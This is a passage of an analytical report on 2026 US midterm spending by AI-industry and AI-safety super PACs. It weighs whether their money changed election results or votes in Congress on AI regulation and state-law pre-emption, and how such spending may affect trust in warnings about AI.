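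The network's own explanation fits its choices as early as March, when it was already spending in safe-seat primaries. Claypool's explanation better explains why the network ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes that figure from Wired.

### How to win 89 per cent of races without changing any

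Suppose a committee supports 48 candidates. Forty of them are favourites with a 97 per cent chance of winning, and the other eight are in even contests. Its advertisements change no votes at all. On average, the number of its candidates who win is:

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5 = 42.8

The committee can truthfully say that 43 of its 48 candidates won, or almost 90 per cent, even though every result would have been the same without the committee.

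A second committee supports 17 candidates, and its advertisements raise each one's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. On average, 10.2 of them win instead of 8.5, so the committee adds nearly two members to Congress. But its win rate is only 60 per cent, and journalists will report that it did much worse than the first committee.

These invented committees deliberately resemble the two AI networks, but they don't show that Public First had more influence than Leading the Future, because 17 races are too few to tell. Even if the second committee's advertisements had no effect, it would win ten or more of its 17 evenly matched races almost a third of the time by chance.

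Win rates also depend on what people count. After the first primaries in March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) scored Leading the Future three out of three. It counted the Republicans who had received $500,000 or more: Jessica Steinmann and Chris Gober in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Fox News later credited the network with four Texans who had "won or advanced to the runoff". Three Public First candidates in Texas also reached runoffs that night, but Axios listed them among the group's "mixed results".

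### The money in competitive races

In *Election results*, Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, counts a general election as competitive if it was rated "Toss-up" or "Lean". Money for the favourite in a race rated "Likely" or "Solid" can't have mattered much, because that candidate would probably have won anyway.

The difference is clearest for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Its spokesman claimed 86 wins in 93 races, or 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts 74 wins in the 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the favourite, and 10 wins in the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. This breakdown covers only crypto money, but Leading the Future copied Fairshake's strategy, and its high win rate probably also comes from backing favourites.

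White's most quoted totals combine crypto and AI spending. The morning after the election, White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing total was crypto money spent unsuccessfully trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. AI groups spent only about $7 million on the losing candidates she lists, more than half of it for Darline Graham of South Carolina.

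White also found that nearly three-quarters of the combined money went into competitive races. Five days before the vote, Sledge reported in The Intercept that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The two findings are compatible because crypto groups spent more than twice as much as AI groups in total and put a large part of it into Ohio. The AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by then, about two-fifths of it on the Bores race, and most of their later money went to safe seats.

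The final share for contested general elections may be somewhat above 5 per cent, because at least some of the money for Graham arrived in the last weeks. Stan gives a total of $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 seats, and the $4.8 million reported for Graham alone would be 6 per cent of that.

A poor record in competitive races does not prove that advertising fails, either. A committee that supports candidates who are likely to lose will have a low win rate even if it improves their chances. The best evidence therefore comes from individual races where the margin was small or where the network spent for reasons other than a candidate's strength in the polls.

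### Valerie Foushee

Foushee's primary in March is the most convincing case for either network. The sitting congresswoman faced Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner she had beaten in 2022, and Public First spent $1.6 million to help her. Axios reported the next day that Foushee led by little more than 1,000 votes, with a recount to come, and she kept the nomination. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" to victory, which is hard to reconcile with that margin.

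The $1.6 million decided the race if it won Foushee at least one vote for every $1,600 or so. Eric Neyman's rule of thumb for an ordinary primary is $100 of campaign money per vote, which implies about $400 per vote for a super PAC, or 4,000 votes for Foushee. His April estimate for Manhattan implies $2,800 per vote, or fewer than 600 votes, but advertising cost far more in Manhattan and voters there had already seen a great deal of it. Foushee would more likely than not have lost without Public First, unless the source of the money put off nearly as many voters as the advertisements attracted.

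The 2022 contest doesn't help to test this, because Foushee also had outside money when she ran against Allam then. United Democracy Project, a super PAC of the pro-Israel group AIPAC, spent $2.1 million to support her, according to Jewish Insider's *Rob Bassin on the impact of the United Democracy Project* (2022), and Bankman-Fried's committee added $1 million.

### Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener

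Rutinel won the Democratic primary in Colorado's 8th District and then beat Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent, in the general election. Chris Larsen's committee, You Can Push Back, spent $977,000 on Rutinel's primary, in addition to the $2 million that Public First sent through the Latino Victory Fund. In the autumn, Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans.

Nearly $3 million is a lot for a House primary and could well have changed the result. The $600,000 spent in the autumn probably did not affect who won the seat, because Democrats were beating Republican incumbents all over the country, including some whom neither AI network opposed, and that is a small sum in a swing district where both parties advertise heavily.

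Wiener needed less help, because he already represented San Francisco in the state senate and was well known there. Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting him, on top of the hard money from employees of AI companies. California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party, so the general election can be competitive even in a city as Democratic as San Francisco. The money may have helped him in November, but he might easily have won anyway, so there is less reason to credit Public First with his seat than with Foushee's.

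Wiener and Rutinel may still have been good choices for Public First. A donor who cares about AI would rather slightly improve the chances of a candidate who has written an AI law than greatly improve the chances of one who will ignore the subject, but a tally of wins counts a victory by either candidate equally.

### The two Illinois comebacks

In Illinois, Leading the Future spent more than $1 million supporting each of two former members of Congress who wanted to return. Melissa Bean won her crowded primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost his.

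Bean's name and previous service gave her an advantage before any advertising began. A million dollars could still have been decisive in a crowded field, and the network has a better claim to have affected the result here than in the many safe seats where it supported an incumbent. Jackson also had a famous name, but he had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million on advertisements against him, roughly offsetting the support for him. Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against another candidate, State Senator Robert Peters. Donna Miller won, and it's impossible to say which of these committees, if any, helped her win.

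### Jimmy Gomez and the newer super PAC

Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organisers, spent more than $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, and $300,000 supporting his challenger, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. White still listed the race as too close to call on the morning after the election, but Gonzalez-Torres later won.

Both candidates were Democrats, so the swing against Trump's party cannot explain the result, and voters could not choose by party. These are good conditions for $1.3 million in spending to change an outcome. The main reason to doubt that it did is that many voters in 2026 were angry with politicians in general. An incumbent vulnerable enough to attract a campaign against him might also lose without it.

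### Republicans who lost with help from Public First

Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary in Alabama's 2nd District, which legislators had redrawn to favour his party. Crypto groups also spent more than $200,000 supporting him. He lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures.

In Florida's 25th District, the AI networks backed opposing candidates. Public First's Republican arm, Defending Our Values, spent nearly $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing one of his primary rivals. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $310,000 supporting the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, during his primary. Singer won the nomination but lost in November.

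In both districts, Public First's money may have helped its preferred Republican win the primary, but both nominees lost the general election. In a better year for Republicans, the same spending could have produced two friendly members of Congress, and a network that wants allies in both parties has to accept some losses of this kind. The other Republicans it backed included Maloy, who won, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who kept his seat after an unexpectedly hard race against the independent Dan Osborn. Public First had spent $263,000 on Ricketts in his primary. Fairshake, the crypto industry's group, spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election, so if any outside group saved Ricketts, it was Fairshake.

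### Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout

Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham, a Republican senator, looked safe until the last weeks of the campaign. Leading the Future's Republican arm and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network, then spent a combined $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the report, to protect her. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, taking 46.5 per cent of the vote according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

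Andrews had called Graham "Data Center Darline", and Carson said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". But the network stepped in because Graham was already in trouble, so her defeat is weak evidence that its support harmed her. The advertisements may have won her some votes, though too few. The millions from the AI industry may also have made the nickname more believable.

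Leading the Future preferred candidates like Flint and Buckhout, Republicans in seats that looked safe, and spent more than $500,000 on each. When Buckhout won her primary in North Carolina's 1st District, Axios wrote that the new district lines "all but" guaranteed her a seat. She lost to Don Davis, the Democratic incumbent. Guardrails Alliance had spent $612,000 against her in the general election.

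It spent more than $1 million against Flint in Montana, well above what Leading the Future had spent to help him. That race was also undecided the next morning. AI money could more plausibly have caused Flint's defeat than the other two, because the contest was close and the attackers outspent his AI supporters by nearly two to one. But Flint was a Republican with Trump's endorsement in a district that Fox News called reliably Republican, so he must already have been in serious difficulty for the race to be so close.

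### A Democratic year

Democrats won far beyond the districts that interested the AI networks, taking Senate seats from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Kansas. White found only $81,000 of AI money in Kansas.

Most voters said inflation was causing them hardship, and those who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats, according to exit polls reported by CBS News (2026). Most also said that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration policy had gone too far and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision. CBS called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump".

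About seven in ten voters under 30 supported the Democrat in their House race, according to the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 voters reported in WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). Two years earlier, that age group had split about evenly between Trump and Kamala Harris. In 2026, about six in ten voters under 30 said opposing Trump was one reason for their vote.

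A swing this broad is enough to explain most of the Republican defeats on both networks' lists, but not the primary results, because voters there were choosing within one party.

### Anger about data centres

The other popular explanation is that voters punished the AI industry for its data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Opinion of these buildings changed very quickly. In September 2025 a poll by Heatmap, a climate news outlet, found the public evenly split on data centres, with 44 per cent in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). A year later candidates in both parties were campaigning against them.

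How much the issue appeared to matter depends on what pollsters asked. In an October NBC News poll, 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. In exit polls, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. Voters could name only one issue in the NBC poll, whereas the exit-poll question allowed them to call inflation, immigration, Trump and data centres all major factors. Even Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), which cites the exit polls as evidence that data centres were an important issue, calls it "silly" to credit the Democrats' margins to any single issue.

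Other surveys measured opinions of AI rather than reasons for voting. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will harm society more than it helps. In a CNBC survey, 63 per cent of registered voters said they would oppose an AI data centre within ten miles of their home, and 52 per cent wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules. The industry was clearly unpopular, but voters who disliked it may still have chosen candidates for other reasons.

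Local ballots included 41 measures on data centres, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and opponents of data centres won all but one or two. Unlike voters choosing a senator, though, who have to weigh many issues, these voters were deciding only about data centres.

Opposition to data centres also came from both parties. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described Chuck Gray, a Republican who won a House primary in Wyoming with advertisements promising to "stop data centers", and Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, who nicknamed his opponent "data center David Crowley". Exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but still voted overwhelmingly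 for their party.

An exit poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, an environmental group, was more favourable to the Democrats. They had a 21-point advantage over Republicans on data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in that result, and voters who trust a party more on an issue may not be voting for it because of that issue.

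Reason also cites an analysis of campaign advertising in which Democrats who emphasised data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having adopted the same position, which left Democrats little to gain by stressing it. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more likely to raise the subject, in which case the difference reflects the districts more than the message.

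Anger over data centres probably added to the Democrats' lead, mainly by giving people another reason to be angry about prices. According to Reason, voters' main worry about data centres was their effect on electricity bills. These voters may also support AI safety rules, but they were not necessarily voting out of fear of a catastrophe.

In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Leading the Future or Public First lost, according to a Fortune count cited by Stan. This is what one would expect if they lost mainly because they were Republicans. If voters had been punishing the industry's allies in particular, Republicans backed by Public First should have fared better than those backed by Leading the Future. The evidence is weak, however, because few voters can have known what each AI group wanted, and Public First's money also came from the AI world.

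## From elections to laws: fear, access and votes in Congress

Donors on both sides spend on elections to get the laws they want. Their money could affect laws by replacing legislators, by giving donors access to those already in office, or by making legislators fear that the next campaign will target them.

### Replacing members

The networks probably changed few votes in Congress by electing people, because most of their candidates would have won anyway. The most likely exception is Valerie Foushee, who kept her nomination by about 1,000 votes with Public First's help. After her re-election, she promised to regulate AI chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards, NDTV Profit reported. Foushee already co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI, so Public First may have helped keep a specialist in Congress. But it may not have gained a vote, because her progressive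 rival might well have voted for the same rules.

Party control matters much more than any of these seats, because the majority party chooses the committee chairs and decides which bills come to a vote. From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The AI networks can take almost no credit for these majorities, since they spent so little on contested general elections.

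### Getting a meeting

Donors are often well connected already, so it is hard to tell whether their donations get them meetings. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* addressed this with a randomised experiment. CREDO, a progressive campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in their districts. The members had all given money to political campaigns, but CREDO chose at random which offices to tell about this. Any difference in how the offices responded could therefore come only from that information or from chance.

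According to a press account on Election Law Blog, 2.4 per cent of congressional offices made the member or the chief of staff available when they thought the visitors were ordinary constituents, compared with 12.5 per cent when they knew the visitors were donors. These percentages correspond to about three offices out of 127 and eight out of 64, so the size of the donors' advantage is uncertain, though chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

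The experiment does not show why donors did better. According to ThinkProgress, the researchers said that officials might hope to raise money from donors, but might also expect them to be better informed or more likely to vote. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, the researchers argued that if unknown donors get extra access this easily, big donors must get it far more readily. That is plausible, but nobody can test it in the same way, because congressional offices already know who someone like Marc Andreessen is.

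The result gives AI safety donors a reason to give openly. Eric Neyman's special donation link showed Alex Bores's staff what the donors cared about, and a similar label seems to have increased access in the experiment.

### From meetings to votes

The evidence that contributions change votes is much weaker than the evidence that they secure meetings. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, reviewed earlier research and found that only one in four studies supported the popular belief that contributions buy legislators' votes.

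Ansolabehere and colleagues also did their own analysis of the relationship between donations and votes. A senator from a farming state will vote for farm subsidies and receive farmers' money, but the money need not have caused the vote. They therefore controlled for lasting differences between legislators and between the places they represent. In effect, they tested whether the same legislator votes differently when she receives more money, and found little relationship. They concluded that the real puzzle is why interest groups give at all, and noted that political giving rises with income, as does spending on most things people enjoy.

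*Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting* (Lalisse, 2022) seems to contradict this, but its findings do not necessarily mean that donations change votes. Lalisse's computer model predicted votes in Congress with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and information about a legislator's funders improved its predictions even when the model already included variables such as party. Donors choose legislators who agree with them, sometimes on matters that party labels do not capture, so a list of donors indicates a legislator's opinions even if the money did not change them.

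These studies are an imperfect guide to the AI networks. Ansolabehere and colleagues published their paper in 2003, seven years before super PACs existed, and studied contributions to legislators rather than the threat of a $10 million campaign against them. They also looked at recorded votes, which would not show whether a donor had used a meeting to persuade a legislator to soften a clause or leave a bill in committee. Congress has held very few recorded votes on AI safety, so a similar study could find almost nothing about AI even if the money had a large effect.

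### How Fairshake's threat was meant to work

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, is the main reason people think fear can influence Congress more cheaply than winning seats can. In 2024 it spent heavily to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Banking Committee and had called for a crackdown on the use of crypto to fund terrorism. The Block's *Former Sen. Sherrod Brown defeats Jon Husted* (2026) puts the cost at $12 million, while CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) puts the industry's spending at $40 million. The smaller figure is probably an early commitment. White recalls that Fairshake announced afterwards, "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

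The defeat removed one critic, but the other 534 members of Congress could also see what had happened to him. Suppose one of them is thinking of sponsoring a strict crypto bill. She believes there is a 5 per cent chance that Fairshake will attack her for it, and that an attack would lower her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or one percentage point

That is a small risk, but sponsoring the bill would gain her even less because hardly any of her voters care about crypto, so she doesn't sponsor it. If many members reason this way, Fairshake has influenced them all for the price of one campaign. $40 million spread over the other 534 members is about $75,000 each.

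The threat of election spending can influence legislators even if Fairshake did not cause Brown's defeat. He was a Democrat in a state that Trump won easily that year, and he might have lost even if the crypto industry had spent nothing against him. But a legislator who can't tell whether the money was decisive may still avoid positions that could draw similar spending against her.

The industry soon got much of what it wanted. In 2025 the GENIUS Act became law, regulating stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. The House also voted 294 to 134 for the CLARITY Act, a broader bill that would divide oversight of crypto between two federal regulators, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026). Republicans held about 220 seats, so more than 70 Democrats must have voted for it. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the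 millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) attributes these gains to Fairshake's spending. But Republicans controlled Congress and the White House and were friendly to crypto, and some Democrats wanted clearer rules for their own reasons. Fear of that spending may have added votes, but nobody knows how many.

The CLARITY Act then failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when 49 senators voted to take it up and 50 voted against, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats objected that the bill would let Trump profit personally from crypto, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* (2026). Fairshake's 2024 reputation in general elections was still intact and it had a large sum to spend, but the threat of that spending could not overcome a strong reason for Democrats to stay together.

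### The threat after Ohio

Fairshake committed $30 million against Brown the same month, as he tried to return to the Senate. It eventually paid $56.5 million of the $64 million that crypto groups spent against him, and a committee supported by the Winklevoss twins, who founded a crypto exchange, paid the rest. Brown won by about four points.

Grigera Naón (2026) wrote in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that the results had upended a seemingly reliable way to turn money into political power. White thinks much of the crypto industry's leverage came from legislators' fear of its dominance, and that this dominance is now much diminished. The failed attack on Brown has also left crypto companies with a more powerful opponent. He could become chair of the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees digital assets, and sources told The Block that he would be unlikely to introduce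 any crypto legislation in that role.

But Brown softened his position during the campaign, telling the New York Times that crypto "has a part, a role, in our economy", according to CryptoPotato. He may have wanted to win over voters who own cryptocurrency, or to give Fairshake less reason to attack him, in which case Fairshake's threat influenced him even though he beat it.

He also won in an exceptionally good year for Democrats. A legislator running in an ordinary year cannot assume she would survive $64 million of hostile advertising. Neither Fairshake's 2024 victory over Brown nor his return is good evidence of whether the group's money decides elections. But legislators can now point to somebody who fought the industry and won, so Fairshake's allies can no longer say that doing so always ends badly.

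Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, believed Leading the Future wanted to create the same fear. Haworth told Wired that the network had tried to "intimidate" legislators into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

AI suited this strategy less well than crypto did, because voters have strong opinions about AI. In the example above, the legislator avoids crypto because opposing the industry gains her nothing. If opposing AI companies would add even two points to her chance of re-election, she should accept the one-point risk. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told Bloomberg that members would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending. He opposes the industry and was speaking just after it had lost several races,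 but the polls support his claim.

### Defending the target

Public First tried to reduce the fear by showing that it would defend a legislator whom Leading the Future attacked. In the same calculation, if a defender can cut the damage from 20 points to five, the expected loss falls from one percentage point to a quarter of a point, and sponsoring a bill becomes a reasonable risk even for a legislator whose voters hardly care. The attacker also gets less for its money, which may make it less willing to attack.

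A promise of protection, like a threat, costs little if nobody has to act on it. Of the members of Congress who might support AI rules, Public First needs enough money to defend only the few whom Leading the Future would actually attack, as long as the others have seen it do so.

The defence of Bores provided mixed evidence for this strategy, because he came close but lost. A cautious legislator could conclude that the safety donors will support her, or that sponsoring an AI bill may bring $8 million in attack spending that her allies can't fully offset.

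The race may have done more to deter Leading the Future's donors. Greg Brockman withdrew his second $25 million amid strong objections from OpenAI employees after the Bores race, according to the Bloomberg report. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. A threat of future spending depends on donors being willing to fund it, so these departures weaken it more directly than a lost election would. Sledge suggests that the New York primary forced the industry to lower its public profile. Public First's spending was only part of the reason, since the public was also becoming more opposed to data centres and more worried about jobs.

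A legislator who relies on one network to protect her from the other exchanges one kind of dependence for another, and her protector may expect something in return. Public First and its allies have also run attacks, so their spending can frighten legislators too.

### The attempts to override state laws

The two networks disagree most clearly on pre-emption, but their money cannot explain the biggest vote on it, because neither network existed yet. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leading the Future registered six weeks later, and Public First began that winter.

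The table lists the main attempts since then. Most of the dates come from two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* and *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*.

| Date | Attempt | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans seek support for similar language | Failed in Congress |
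| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | Task force set up; some states risk losing federal broadband money |
| March 2026 | White House proposes a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No law |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposes that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Agency asked for comments |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers | Sponsor is rewriting it |

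*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes Republicans' second attempt, in November 2025. Leading the Future had announced a very large budget by then, but the law did not pass. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that both parties disliked "preempting with nothing", meaning blocking state laws without replacing them with federal rules. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, still said in July 2026 that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

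The industry made more progress with the president than with Congress. Miller and colleagues estimate that Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in election donations, mainly to Republicans. That is more than twice what they and their firm gave to Leading the Future. Such donors presumably had no trouble getting the White House to listen to them. But the administration had its own reasons to favour light regulation, so the access may have changed nothing.

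Other kinds of pressure had clearer effects on the states. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were fighting it in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents. He withdrew it, then campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state senate in June, as Axios reported. He plans to bring the bill back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

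### How New York weakened the RAISE Act

Bores's own law, the RAISE Act, became weaker before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to looser reporting requirements and smaller penalties, and signed the act in December 2025. The changes brought it closer to a similar law in California. Leading the Future supported the final version, and its co-leader Josh Vlasto cites this support as proof that the group does not oppose all state laws.

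The group still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had wanted a stricter version of the law, according to CNBC. The group spent most of that money after Hochul had signed the law, so it cannot have been trying to change it. This fits the view that the group chose Bores as a warning to others.

Given the timing, the threat could have influenced Hochul. Leading the Future had named Bores as its target in November, and Hochul faced an election the next year. But there is no public evidence that the group threatened her. She already had a model in California, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws the same month she acted. Ordinary lobbying and a wish to match California are enough to explain what she did.

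### Politicians who took the help and went their own way

Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. This is the network's most awkward case, because a governor can sign the kind of law it wants to prevent.

Donalds may simply have followed the voters, but he may also have realised that a ban on state laws would take power away from him. Governors of both parties share an interest in keeping that power. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

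Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, has called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". Leading the Future also says it wants national rules, and McAdams did not say whether those rules should replace state laws, so his position conflicts with the network's less than it seems to. The best test of whether they disagree would be his vote on a bill that set weak federal guardrails and overrode stronger state ones.

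Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 of support, took a position closer to the network's. He said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". This does not show that the money influenced him either, since the network presumably chose him because it expected him to hold such views.

An outside group has little leverage over a politician once he has won. It cannot legally trade its help for a promise to vote a certain way, and it cannot take back advertisements that have already run. It can only withhold its help at the next election or support his opponent. A new governor who has four years ahead of him in office and faces an angry public has little reason to worry about either.

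### Why stopping a bill is easier

A federal AI law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. An opponent only has to stop it at one of these points. Suppose a bill has a 70 per cent chance of passing each of them, and the chances are independent:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

An opponent who halves the chance of success at one stage reduces the overall chance to 17 per cent, while a supporter who makes one stage certain raises it only to 49 per cent. The opponent changes the odds slightly more and has a much easier task.

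The difficulty of passing bills helps anyone who prefers the status quo. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", which sounded like a warning to the network's opponents. But the network's main aim, a national standard that replaces state laws, also needs 60 votes. Supporters of state laws have used that difficulty to their advantage since 2025.

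As a result, each side can stop the other in Congress. The industry can probably block strict federal rules as long as 41 senators or the president will help it. Its opponents can block pre-emption, and while they do, states can keep passing laws. Deadlock is therefore worse for Leading the Future than it would be if the industry faced no state rules. But people who fear a catastrophe may think that keeping a few state laws is not nearly enough.

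### Congress since the November vote

The clearest change since the election is in the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest AI models. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote it. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version they introduced in July would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

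On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which the federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The simplest explanation is her party's new majority, which from January will let Democrats pass a bill in the House without Republican votes.

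More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond to AI incidents. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has joined two Democrats in publishing an outline for further AI legislation. The network may have helped her stay in Congress, but she, like Foushee, had already worked on AI risks before receiving its support.

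None of this suggests that Leading the Future has frightened Congress into silence, though some members may have decided not to sponsor bills because of it, and nobody outside their offices would know. Brad Carson of Public First said in July that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them. CNBC linked the increase to worries about powerful new models. Those worries would probably have reached Congress without either network's money.

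New laws are still a long way off. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they need in the Senate. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of both chambers, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects hearings and investigations to come first and considers pre-emption by Congress far less likely than before. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as a chance for a compromise on lighter rules. His employer, the libertarian Cato Institute, generally favours less regulation, but he is right about the numbers.

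Legislators negotiating such a compromise will have the next campaign in mind. Leading the Future says it will keep spending in 2028, while Guardrails Alliance has said it will oppose candidates backed by the AI industry, according to UA.News. Members may face attacks from Leading the Future if they vote for strict rules, or from Guardrails Alliance if they accept the industry's help.

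## Whether campaign money makes warnings about AI less believable

People who fear a catastrophe from AI depend more on being believed than most interest groups do. Farmers who want a subsidy can point to last year's harvest, but AI safety donors ask voters and legislators to accept burdens now because of a danger that has not yet arrived. Most of the people they ask can't judge the technical evidence for themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust the person giving the warning.

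A warning is persuasive if the hearer thinks the speaker would have kept quiet had there been no danger. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and a researcher tells her that it is. She believes that a researcher with no other motive would say this 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. After hearing him, she should put the chance of danger at:

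(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

Now suppose she suspects that he wants to help a company or a party, and would give the same warning 60 per cent of the time even if AI were safe:

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.25

A listener who suspects that a researcher has a second motive for warning about AI may hardly be moved by the warning, even if the researcher is sincere and right. Campaign money can create that suspicion, but only if the listener hears about the money and did not already suspect the researcher.

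Campaign spending could reduce trust in warnings about AI if people connect the donors with Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, suspect them of a commercial motive, see AI safety as one party's cause, or dislike advertisements that win votes by talking about issues other than AI.

### The association with FTX

Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) describes Bankman-Fried as effective altruism's standard bearer until his fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*. Anyone who wants to discredit warnings about AI can therefore easily link them to a convicted fraudster.

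A memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 still used Bankman-Fried's name to attack effective altruism. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that a political adviser to Trump had written it. The adviser claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of its builders. The memo also listed many unpopular ideas, but did not link Bankman-Fried to them.

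Public concern about AI still grew after the FTX scandal. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, 38 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released the month FTX collapsed. Some of the best-known people who began warning about AI in 2023, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried.

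The fraud may have done more lasting harm among politicians, though this is a guess, since nobody seems to have asked them. Hundreds of them had to return his money, which gives them better reason than most voters to be wary of the next rich donor with an unusual cause.

### Commercial interest and the charge of capture

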